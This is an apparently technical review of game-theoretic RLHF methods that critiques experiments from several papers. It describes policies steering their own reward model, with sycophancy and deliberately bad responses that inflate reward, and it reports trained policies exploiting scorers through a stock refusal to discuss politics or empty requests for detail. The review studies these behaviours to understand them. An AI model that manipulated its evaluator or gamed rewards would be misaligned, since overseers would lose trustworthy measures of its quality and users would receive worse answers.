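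This game is not zero-sum, so the Leader's value is not a worst-case guarantee. In a zero-sum game, a Follower that departs from its best response can only help the Leader. Here the Follower's objective is to predict labels, not to lower the policy's reward, and a reward model fitted to slightly different data might score the same policy much lower. The pessimistic critic in SPAC does provide a worst-case guarantee, because it lowers the policy's reward as far as the data allow. The STA-RLHF value is also measured in the reward model's scores, so a high value can mean either that the responses are good or that the reward model scores them too highly.

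### The gradient term that ordinary training drops

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what a Leader that anticipates retraining would optimise. At the Follower's minimum, ∇_φ L = 0. Differentiating this condition shows how the fitted reward model moves when the policy changes:

dφ*/dθ = −[∇²_φφ L]^(−1) ∇²_φθ L.

The chain rule then splits the Leader's gradient into two terms:

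dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

One part of the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, measures how much reward the policy gains by changing the data on which the reward model will train.

They also rewrite the steering term as a bonus on individual responses. Let ℓ(x, y; φ) be the reward model's error on one response. The influence function, I(x, y) = −[∇²_φφ L]^(−1) ∇_φ ℓ(x, y; φ*), gives the direction and speed at which the fitted parameters move when that response gets slightly more weight in the training data. Let ḡ be the average of ∇_φ r_φ over the policy's own responses. The foresighted Leader then behaves as if it were maximising the effective reward

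r̃(x, y) = r_φ*(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y),

with the same KL penalty. A response earns a bonus if training on it would raise the rewards of the policy's responses in general. With pairwise labels the formula is the same, except that the influence comes from the Bradley-Terry loss and averages over the reference responses used for comparison.

Standard iterative RLHF maximises r_φ* alone. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves to responses that the reward model overrates and, by the time retraining corrects those ratings, has moved on to others.

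They prove a version of this for one simple case. The response is a vector y, the reward model is linear, r(y) = w·y, and the true utility is a bell-shaped peak around an ideal response. The policy incurs a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² and computes its exact best response in each round. Its responses then stay on the line set by the reward model's initial weights and settle past the best point on that line. With the utility and penalty from the paper's linear experiment, and initial weights of typical size, the final utility is about 3.9 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for the best point on the line. Without weight decay, retraining makes the reward model's score for the final response exactly right but leaves the scores of nearby responses wrong, because the model still predicts that going further along the line would raise the reward.

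### Whether foresight corrects the policy

Gauthier and colleagues describe the foresighted Leader as "naturally self-correcting" because it would discount responses that the reward model overrates. However, they also remark that a response earns a positive bonus if generating it pushes the reward model toward overestimating that response's reward, and they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model in this way.

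A small example, which is not in the paper, shows how badly foresight can fail. A policy chooses between a good response with true utility 1 and a terrible one with true utility −10. The reward model has a single parameter, φ, and gives the good response a reward of φ and the terrible one −2φ. It minimises its average squared error on the policy's responses.

An ordinary policy always gives the good response, so the reward model fits φ = 1 and true utility is 1, the best possible. A foresighted Leader gets a higher average reward by giving the terrible response 10% of the time. Fitting the terrible response's utility of −10 raises φ to 2.23, which also raises the reward for the good response to 2.23. The policy's average reward rises from 1 to 1.56, while its average true utility falls from 1 to −0.1.

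The effective reward formula gives the same answer. When φ = 1, the terrible response has a reward of −2, which is 8 too high. But training on it would increase φ, so the formula adds a steering bonus of 16, making its effective reward 14, compared with 1 for the good response. The loss is strongly convex in φ, and the result still holds with a small KL penalty, so the example satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

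Foresight does correct the policy if, in addition, the reward model includes a free constant and minimises squared error without regularisation. The model's average error on the policy's responses must then be zero, so the policy's average reward equals its average true utility, and the foresighted Leader maximises true utility minus the KL penalty. This argument fails for pairwise labels, because a constant added to every reward cancels in each comparison.

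### What FPO optimises

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering bonus to the policy's objective with a weight λ. Computing the exact bonus requires inverting a matrix with one row for every reward-model parameter, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. They drop the matrix, use the reward model's current parameters, and replace the average gradient ḡ with the gradient for the response being scored. With squared error and true utility U, the bonus becomes

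−(r_φ(x, y) − U(x, y)) ‖∇_φ r_φ(x, y)‖².

The last replacement changes the incentive. The exact bonus rewards a response for raising the policy's rewards overall, while the simplified bonus rewards it only for raising its own reward. The simplified bonus therefore always penalises overrated responses. In the example above, the terrible response's bonus of +16 becomes a penalty of −32. The self-correction comes from this simplification, not from the equilibrium of the game.

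It also comes from knowing U. If c = λ‖∇_φ r_φ‖², the corrected reward equals (1 − c)r_φ + cU, a weighted combination of the learned reward and the true utility. In the linear experiment, c is 1.2 at the ideal response, so the policy there is almost directly maximising U, which the reward model was supposed to estimate.

Because nobody has U in practice, a second variant, lookahead FPO, estimates the error from how the reward model changed in its last update. If a response's reward has just fallen, the method treats the response as having been overrated. For pairwise labels, it uses the change in the reward gap between two responses. Retraining on comparisons can only reveal errors that the labels contradict, so lookahead FPO cannot detect a mistake that the annotators also make.

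### The simulated experiments

The linear experiment used 50-dimensional responses, with three dimensions that affected utility and 47 that were noise. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy drifted into the noise dimensions and its true utility fell, while FPO ended near the ideal response. A harder version used ten dimensions and a neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. It ran for 4,000 rounds of 15 policy steps each, and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent responses. Standard training again failed to reach the optimum, while FPO came close, and this result held over five random seeds. Both experiments gave FPO access to the true utility.

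Two other changes helped standard training without FPO. Enlarging the hidden layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping every past response in the training data let the policy approach the optimum, but increasing the number of stored responses from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. A developer with a large reward model and a full archive of comparisons may therefore gain little from FPO, at least in problems like this one.

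The theorem assumes that the space of prompts and responses is compact, that the policy gives every response positive probability, and that the policy, reward and loss are smooth. The most demanding assumption is that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points during the neural experiment, and it failed at all of them. Dropping the matrix still changed the direction of the correction very little (average cosine similarity 0.96). That comparison does not test the replacement of ḡ, which reversed the sign in the example.

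### The Llama experiment

In the language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. The policy wrote eight short candidates, and the highest-scoring one became its next training example. Standard RLHF used the learned reward as the score, and FPO added its correction. The reward model then learned from a comparison between the chosen candidate and a reference response. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable, which makes its loss convex. The theory requires the reward model to be close to its best response, but it was not, because the policy and the reward model each took one update every four rounds.

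A frozen copy of the same Llama model stood in for human annotators. It rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text, so the "true preference" was for responses that the original model was likely to write. Gauthier and colleagues then tested the trained models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
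|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with oracle against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version with the oracle had more information than the others, because it had access to the oracle's output for all eight candidates, while the others had information only about the chosen one. Its correction also favoured text to which the original model assigned high probability, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The paper does not compare this version with such a penalty or with the original model, so the gain may come from staying close to the original model.

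Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. Its win rate is 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. All training used a single random seed. In this run, however, the estimate behind the method got the direction of the reward model's error right for about 93% of candidates.

The judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods, which favours cautious answers. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard model correctly answered that none do, while the model trained with the oracle declined to answer. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the differences on TruthfulQA do not reflect a general loss of ability.

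### When the reward designer moves first

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of play. The Leader is a designer who has a learned estimate of the user's utility, r_U, and chooses the reward r given to the language model, which can be any reward between 0 and a limit B. The Follower is the language model, which maximises r minus the KL penalty. The designer wants the resulting policy to have the highest average r_U.

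In the motivating example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a KL weight of 1, training on these true values raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, which gives the user an average utility of 1.23. If the designer instead assigns rewards of 0 to the left-leaning answer and 3 to the neutral one, the share rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

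Wang and colleagues prove that the best bounded reward gives B to responses with r_U above a threshold and 0 to those below it, with a separate threshold for each prompt. Raising the reward of one response takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. This increases average utility exactly when the response is better than the current average, so the designer should set each reward to B or 0. The threshold must therefore equal the average utility of the policy it produces, and they prove that only one value satisfies this condition. A developer can estimate that value by bisection, using responses sampled from the base model.

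The theorem shows that this reward is optimal for a fixed KL weight and a fixed limit B, but not that shaping beats ordinary training with a smaller KL weight. In the political example, shaped rewards of 0 and 3 give the same policy as the true values with a KL weight of 1/3.

With more than two responses, shaping can do worse than ordinary training. Suppose the base model gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the user values them at 0, 1 and 2. With B = 3 and a KL weight of 1, the optimal shaped reward boosts only the best response and achieves an average utility of 1.52. Ordinary training with a KL weight of 0.47 reaches the same KL divergence from the base model and achieves 1.59. In general, among all policies at a given KL divergence, training on r_U itself gives the highest average r_U.

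The limit B guarantees that no response becomes more than exp(B/τ) times as likely as under the base model. This restricts how far an error in r_U can distort the policy, but the Leader treats r_U as the truth, so it has no protection against errors within that limit. If the top response in the last example is actually worth 0, the shaped policy's utility is 0.14, while the ordinary policy's is 0.31 because it also favours the middle response.

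In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the shaped reward to steer a fixed model as it generated text. Using GPT-4 as judge, they report average win-tie rates above 66% against every baseline. This measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would each score 66% if about a third of their comparisons were ties.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

The kind of optimisation that exploits an evaluator can also help find its errors. Formenti and colleagues use their ensemble-disagreement game for this. The payoff is the variance of the models' predicted preference probabilities, which the Follower tries to raise and the Leader tries to lower.

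Formenti and colleagues search for adversarial triplets, each made up of a prompt and two responses. A triplet is ε-adversarial if the ensemble's average prediction favours the wrong response and the true preference probability is more than ε away from one half, which excludes near-ties. Checking either condition requires the true preference, which is unavailable during training, so they use disagreement within the ensemble to pick candidates. A triplet is an α-candidate if its variance is high enough to place it in the top fraction α of triplets from the untrained policies.

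Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced human annotators and labelled 89,625 comparisons. Five preference models, all built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, were each trained on about 10,000 of these comparisons, with no prompts shared between models. The ensemble of five matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels on 75.7% of 37,614 held-out comparisons. It matched 92.0% of the labels in the tenth of comparisons where the five models disagreed least, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

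A score that measures how close the ensemble's average prediction is to one half detected errors better than variance did. The tenth of comparisons it ranked highest had an error rate of 47.5%, compared with 40.6% for variance. However, this score would fail as a payoff because the Follower could maximize it by copying the Leader's response, which would make every model predict exactly one half. If variance is the payoff, the Follower gains nothing by copying, because a copied pair has zero variance.

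Formenti and colleagues started both players from the same small Qwen model and trained them on 2,000 prompts. On new prompts, 33.7% of the trained players' triplets were candidates at α = 0.1, compared with 10.0% for the untrained players. The oracle then labelled 1,600 triplets from each pair of players, using 11 queries per triplet. Among the trained players' triplets, 9.6% were both candidates and errors, compared with 4.4% for the untrained players. With ε = 0.3, which requires a clear true preference, these rates were 7.0% and 2.6%, respectively.

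These yields are per triplet generated. Per label, the comparison reverses, because the untrained players' triplets contained more errors overall.

| Triplets sent for labelling | Share that are errors | Triplets generated for every 100 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained players, chosen at random | 34.3% | 100 |
| Untrained players, candidates only | About 44% | About 1,000 |
| Trained players, chosen at random | 19.4% | 100 |
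| Trained players, candidates only | 29.7% | About 300 |

The 44% is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 4.4% yield by the 10% share of candidates. Human labels usually cost far more than generated text, so a developer who wants to find as many errors as possible on a fixed labelling budget would do better to generate many triplets from the untrained model and label those with the most disagreement. The trained players might still find more useful errors, such as ones that an optimised policy would exploit. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so they leave open whether doing so would make the evaluator more robust.

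The Follower followed instructions better when the Leader was trained too. It satisfied every instruction in 35.1% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 28.3% when the Leader stayed fixed. This suggests that a fixed Leader lets the Follower provoke disagreement by writing responses that ignore the prompt, though the experiment did not compare how many errors the two Followers found.

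The trained Leader also won 54.9% of comparisons against a Nash policy and 50.7% against an SLHF Leader, judged by the same oracle. The training runs were not closely matched, because Formenti and colleagues trained their own players for 500 updates with a limit of 1,500 tokens per response, and the two baselines for 63 updates with a limit of 512.

### Errors that the ensemble shares

Disagreement reveals only part of an ensemble's error. If p̂_i is model i's prediction, p̄ the ensemble's average and p the true preference probability, then

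average of (p̂_i − p)² = variance of the p̂_i + (p̄ − p)².

The game's payoff is the variance alone. If all five models predict 0.9 where the truth is 0.1, the variance is zero and the Follower gains nothing by finding the triplet. The Leader is rewarded for agreement, even when the models all make the same error. At equilibrium, the game limits how much disagreement a Follower can provoke without limiting the ensemble's error.

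Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble members may agree on an incorrect preference, and this happened in their held-out data. Of the 9,155 errors, about 300 were in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and about 1,500 were in the tenth with the most. A developer who labelled only the comparisons with the most disagreement would therefore miss about five-sixths of the errors.

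The experiment cannot measure errors that come from the labels, because the same oracle supplied the training labels and judged the results. Any bias in the oracle therefore counts as correct. Using different training prompts and random seeds makes the models' sampling errors differ, but it does not make the models differ on a mistake that all their training data contain, such as the annotators' preference for a confident but wrong medical answer in the earlier example.

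## What experiments show

Experimenters can directly check whether a policy keeps its guaranteed win rate only when they know the true preferences. In simulated control tasks and small games, they specify those preferences themselves. In language-model experiments, a preference model or an AI judge is used in place of people, and any errors it makes affect the results.

### Control tasks with programmed preferences

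"A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2024) introduced the self-play method SPO and tested it on control tasks, in which an agent moves through a simulated environment and a programmed rule compares whole runs. The baseline learned a Bradley-Terry reward from the same kind of comparisons and used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. It was stronger than ordinary RLHF because it updated its reward model throughout training, and it performed worse when the reward model was frozen partway through.

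With three options and cyclic majorities, SPO came very close to the exact Nash policy for a range of group sizes, while the baseline usually settled on a single option. A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot on a plane divided into eight sectors. Each run lost to runs that ended in the next sector around the circle, and between runs that ended in the same sector, the one further from the centre won. During training, the robot's end points traced full circles. The average over training therefore resembled the Nash policy, as the theorem for SPO guarantees, but a developer who kept only the last policy would probably get a robot that heads in one direction.

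The noise test flipped each comparison with a fixed probability. This leaves the exact Nash policy unchanged, yet SPO did noticeably worse than the baseline in some environments and about as well in others. SPO scores a run by its win rate against a short queue of recent runs, typically 10 to 100. If 20% of comparisons are flipped, a run that is truly better than all 10 runs in its queue scores 0.8 on average, with a standard error of 0.13. The baseline's reward model averages over far more comparisons. SPO's designers suggest that learning a preference model might close the gap.

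SPO did better than the baseline when the preferences depended on the whole run. The rule favoured a high total reward, provided that the last quarter of the run earned no more than a limit r_max. An agent that earns at a steady rate can total at most 4r_max, so exceeding that figure requires earning more early on and then slowing down. SPO consistently exceeded 4r_max, while the baseline often did not. The baseline's reward model scored each step separately, so it could not represent a limit on one part of a run. This wrong functional form clearly hurt the baseline, although a reward model that scored whole runs could also have represented the rule.

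### Small games with a fragile majority

Ahmed and colleagues tested robust training on 60 games with three responses each. In every game the majority preferences form a cycle, with two large majorities of 75% to 90% and a slim one of 51.5% to 54%. A small error can reverse the slim majority, and one response then beats both others. The baseline, which they call NashMD, solves the game for the estimated preferences. Robust training adds an adversary that can change those preferences within a radius ρ. At ρ = 0.2, an adversary that concentrates the whole change on one pair can turn a 53% majority into a 22% minority.

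| Training radius | Gain in worst-case value over NashMD at the same radius | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

The robust policy improved the worst case in all 60 games when the test radius matched the training radius, and at every larger radius tested. At smaller test radii, it was sometimes too cautious and did worse than the baseline. The policy trained at a radius of 0.4 beat the baseline in none of the games at a test radius of 0.05 and in only a quarter of them at 0.10. The policy trained at 0.2 was also worse than the baseline on average at 0.05.

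Ahmed and colleagues call the large majorities "untouchable" because their formula, which is wrong, puts the budget needed to reverse one at 0.5 or more. Bringing a majority of 1/2 + S down to a tie takes a budget of −½ log(1 − 4S²), which ranges from 0.14 to 0.51 in these games. The adversary can therefore undo a large majority in about a quarter of the games at ρ = 0.2 and in about four-fifths at ρ = 0.4. The gains in the table come partly from protection against errors much larger than a reversed near-tie.

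The paper states that its experiments "verify no guarantee". One reason is that the paper proves convergence for a different training method from the one it uses in these games. Another is that the error which this proof allows is at least ρ/(4τ) unless a further assumption holds. With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, this lower bound is 1, which is the entire range of a win rate.

The paper does not make a direct comparison with the SLHF Leader, but a typical game from this family allows one. In one such game, A beats B 52.75% of the time, B beats C 82.5% of the time and C beats A 82.5% of the time. Without KL penalties, the Nash policy plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The Leader always plays B, whose lowest win rate is 47.25%, against A. The robust policy for ρ = 0.2 plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.22, 0.59 and 0.19.

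| Guaranteed win rate | Rival cannot see the response, estimate correct | Rival cannot see the response, worst error within 0.2 | Rival reads the response, estimate correct | Rival reads the response, worst error within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| SLHF Leader | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Robust policy | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Robust training lowers performance here by six points if the preference estimate is right and raises it by about three if the estimate is wrong in the worst way. The Leader is strongest against a rival that has access to its response, but an error in the preferences removes most of that advantage. This is because the Leader relies on a single response, so the adversary can use its whole budget on one pair.

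### The Leader, the Follower and a second generation

Pásztor and colleagues compared SLHF with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises a reward. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, for 1,000 steps. The preferences came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated each attribute as a separate annotator with its own reward model, and counted lower complexity and verbosity as better. They defined the preference for one response over another as the share of the five reward models that scored the first response higher. For 57% of prompts, a sample of 20 responses contained at least one preference cycle.

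The same preference function supplied the training signal and the scores below, which give the average preference for the row over the column.

| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD | SLHF Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.593 | – | 0.393 | 0.387 |
| Nash-MD | 0.721 | 0.607 | – | 0.497 |
| SLHF Leader | 0.734 | 0.613 | 0.503 | – |
| SLHF Follower | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.605 |

The Leader and Nash-MD tied at this size, so changing the equilibrium made no measurable difference to the first answer. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Leader did worse than Nash-MD despite training for 2,000 steps to Nash-MD's 1,500. The gain comes from the Follower, which revises the Leader's answer in a second generation.

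Training a model to revise matters, because a second generation alone does not reliably improve the answer. Pásztor and colleagues asked each model to improve its own answer, using the prompt that the Follower receives. The scorer preferred the revision to the original 60.6% of the time for SLHF, 54.9% for the untrained model, 49.3% for Nash-MD and 40.3% for RLOO. The experiment does not show that revising must be learned in a leader-follower game, because there was no control in which a Follower learned to improve the answers of a fixed Nash-MD model.

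Reading the opponent's answer, which separates the two games in theory, also made little difference. The Follower won 59.4% of comparisons with Nash-MD when it revised the Leader's answer and 60.0% when it revised Nash-MD's own answer. In the first case, the Follower had not seen Nash-MD's answer, and a Nash equilibrium policy should win at least half of such comparisons. KL regularisation weakens this guarantee, but with a penalty weight of 0.001, Nash-MD's win rate at equilibrium could be 9.4 points below one half only if the Follower were at least 94 nats further from the reference policy than Nash-MD. If the Follower is closer than that, Nash-MD had not reached its equilibrium, and the comparison reflects how well each method was trained as much as the solution it was meant to find.

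In another test, each system produced the same number of answers, N, to a prompt. The reward model for one randomly chosen attribute picked the best answer, which was then compared with the best of N from the starting model. With one answer, SLHF scored 0.738 and Nash-MD 0.726. With two, SLHF rose to 0.773 while Nash-MD fell to 0.718, and further answers changed the scores little. The Follower therefore keeps its advantage when both systems produce equally many answers, provided the user picks the best one as reliably as the reward model does.

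### SLHF at eight billion parameters

For a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from preferences. A 70-billion-parameter critic model compared its responses during training. They evaluated the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and on the instruction-following test IFEval.

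| Model | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, raw (%) | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 14.3 | 67.5 |
| DPO from the same starting model | 33.4 | 40.2 | 75.2 |
| SLHF Leader | 35.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| SLHF Follower | 44.6 | 34.5 | 61.9 |

The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers. On that measure the Follower beats DPO by 11 points and the Leader by less than two. On the raw rate DPO beats both, so the ranking depends on the length correction. The DPO model also learned from the outputs and feedback of frontier models, so the comparison is uneven whichever model scores higher. The table includes no Nash or self-play method, so these results don't show whether moving first matters at this scale.

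The Follower's revisions often broke instructions that the Leader had followed. Most of the ten-point drop on IFEval existed before training. The starting model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 59.9% when it received the Follower's prompt, which Pásztor and colleagues tentatively attribute to the longer context. Training recovered only two points of that loss. They suggest adding a reward for following verifiable instructions, because the judge's preference alone does not ensure that revisions follow them.

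### Self-labelling from 2,000 comparisons

Chu and colleagues tested SSAPO with 2,000 labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 60,000. After an initial round of DPO, the model labelled the remaining 58,000 prompts itself, in batches of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The main baseline, SPA, also labels its own data but has no adversary.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, raw (%) | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
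|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the 2,000 labels | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.4 | 35.8 | 6.68 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SPA | 21.9 | 25.0 | 7.86 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.3 | 40.1 | 8.03 |

Chu and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from the SPA paper instead of rerunning the methods. SSAPO's gains on AlpacaEval are large, but the Mistral model did worse with SSAPO than with DPO on MT-Bench, which covers mathematics and coding as well as writing.

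Much of the AlpacaEval gain does not depend on the adversary. Mistral scored 19.8% with the adversary switched off (radius ε = 0), far above DPO, and 23.2% at ε = 0.05. Other settings changed the score by as much. SSAPO approximates the loss with straight-line segments, and going from six segments to seven cut the score from 23.2% to 19.1%, below the result with no adversary. A finer approximation should bring training closer to the robust objective, so this drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that the objective produced the gain. Chu and colleagues suspect that instability in the solver caused the drop.

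The printed algorithm weights each comparison by a sum of coefficients, but a constraint in the adversary's problem makes that sum equal one. Every comparison therefore has the same weight, and the update is ordinary DPO on self-labelled data, apart from an optional penalty that pulls reward gaps towards the adversary's values. The code may compute the weights differently, but it is unclear from the printed version why the radius would matter.

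To test robustness, Chu and colleagues flipped 25% of the initial 2,000 labels and repeated the whole procedure.

| Model | Original labels, length-controlled / raw (%) | 25% flipped, length-controlled / raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 26.9 / 31.9 | 19.7 / 18.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.3 / 40.1 | 43.7 / 46.7 |

Mistral's scores fell by 7–13 percentage points, which the paper reports as 7–13%. Relative to the original scores, the losses are 27% and 42%. LLaMA improved by ten points when a quarter of its labels were wrong, which the paper interprets as a form of regularisation. Large variation between runs would also explain the improvement, and Mistral's scores with the original labels differ between the two tables by up to four points. The test did not include a DPO or SPA model trained on the same flipped labels, so it cannot show that the adversary reduced the damage.

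The flips also go far beyond what the theory covers. If a policy ranked every original pair correctly with a gap of 1, flipping a quarter of the labels would move the distribution of gaps by 0.5, 50 times the recommended radius of 0.01.

### Robust Nash training with language models

After experiments on small games, Ahmed and colleagues used 8,000 prompts from IMDb film reviews. A language model wrote eight continuations of each, and the policy only had to choose among them. Three scoring rules represented annotators who like detailed, concise or balanced text, and their average served as the estimated preferences. For each prompt, the researchers drew 600 altered preference functions and counted how many favoured the robust policy over NashMD.

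With a training radius of 0.01, the robust policy performed better under 98.6% of the alterations at a test radius of 0.05 and under 84.4% at a test radius of 0.5. With a training radius of 0.15, the corresponding figures were 93.4% and 76.6%. Shifting the weights of the three annotator groups, a more realistic change, produced similar figures. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that even a small training radius protects against preferences far from the estimate.

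The pattern is better explained by a lead that one policy already had under the original estimate. A fixed policy's win rate over another is a weighted sum of preference probabilities, so random alterations that raise and lower those probabilities about equally often cannot put one policy ahead 98.6% of the time unless it was already ahead. Larger alterations reverse that lead more often, so the figure falls as the radius grows. In the tabular games, by contrast, the adversary chose the worst alteration, and the benefit of robust training grew with the error until the error exceeded the training radius.

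A policy can beat the exact regularised Nash policy under the estimated preferences only if it is further from the reference policy. The robust policy therefore probably put more weight on its most likely continuations, or the baseline had not fully converged. The measure also counts a win rate of 50.1% as a full success, so the 98.6% figure does not measure the size of the lead.

The summarisation test is more demanding because its judges were not used in training. Ahmed and colleagues trained models with up to about 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They estimated preferences in two ways, with a Bradley-Terry model and with PairRM, a small model that reads both summaries together. Three larger language models compared the robust policy's summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 posts.

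| Trained model and source of preferences | Training radius | Win rate, DeepSeek-R1 judge | Win rate, Gemma-4 judge | Win rate, Nemotron-3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, PairRM | 0.01 | 0.708 | 0.577 | 0.492 |
| Qwen-1.5B, PairRM | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| Qwen-1.5B, Bradley-Terry | 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.506 | 0.764 |
| Qwen-1.5B, Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 0.01 | 0.542 | 0.518 | 0.462 |
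| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 0.640 | 0.720 | 0.583 |

At a radius of 0.05, the robust policy clearly won all nine comparisons, given a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. At a radius of 0.01, it won four, tied four and lost one. These results are the best evidence in these papers that a robust method can hold up under preferences it was not trained on.

The comparison with NashMD does not isolate the effect of the adversary that alters preferences, because the robust method also replaces NashMD's opponent, a mixture of the current and reference models, with a separately trained Follower. Testing a version with the trained Follower but no preference adversary would separate the two effects. Nobody measured how far the judges' preferences are from the estimated ones either, so it is unknown whether the judges' preferences fall inside the radius.

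The judges also disagree. With PairRM preferences, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the win rate by 8 points according to DeepSeek-R1 and raised it by 24 according to Nemotron-3. In one published example, Nemotron-3 chose a summary because it was shorter, while the other two judges chose the longer one because it gave more context. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the radius.

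### What judge-scored win rates leave out

A policy may score highly with the model that supplied its training signal only because it has learned to exploit that model. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the policy trained with RLOO beat the starting model in 59% of comparisons, but Pásztor and colleagues found that it had collapsed to a stock reply that apologised and declined to discuss politics. The reply scored well because it was short and simple, which satisfied two of the five attributes. On helpfulness, the policy won only 32% of comparisons.

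SLHF also exploited the scorer. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best-scoring model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. On held-out comparisons, the reward models behind these scores agreed with human ratings 78% of the time for verbosity but only 59% to 61% of the time for coherence, helpfulness and correctness, where guessing would give 50%.

An independent judge only partly solves this problem, because AI judges and the models that supplied the training signal may both favor confident or well-formatted answers. A margin of error based on 1,000 prompts reflects the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs, which the SSAPO results suggest can be large.

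None of the language-model experiments measures a worst-case win rate over all rivals. A comparison with one opponent gives only an upper bound on it. SLHF's Follower beats the Leader 60.5% of the time, so under the learned preferences, the Leader's worst-case win rate against a rival that sees its answer is at most 39.5%. A stronger Follower could lower this bound.

The models are also small, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may follow a revision prompt better without special training, which would shrink the Follower's advantage, or they may find more errors in the scorer.

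None of the four papers behind these results compares leader-follower, robust minimax and self-play methods under the same misspecification. SLHF and robust Nash training were each tested against a version of Nash-MD, but with different data, judges and starting models, so their margins are not comparable. The AlpacaEval scores of 35.0% for the SLHF Leader and 33.3% for SSAPO are not comparable either, for the same reason. Formenti and colleagues compared a Nash policy and an SLHF Leader with their own method, but they did not shift the preferences, and the training was unequal.

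Random label flips would be a poor way to compare the robustness of these methods. Without KL penalties, they change neither the exact Nash policy nor the exact SLHF Leader, so any difference in the results would come from sampling and training. A test that separates the equilibria needs errors that reverse some majority preferences and leave others unchanged. It also needs new rivals trained against each finished policy under the true preferences.
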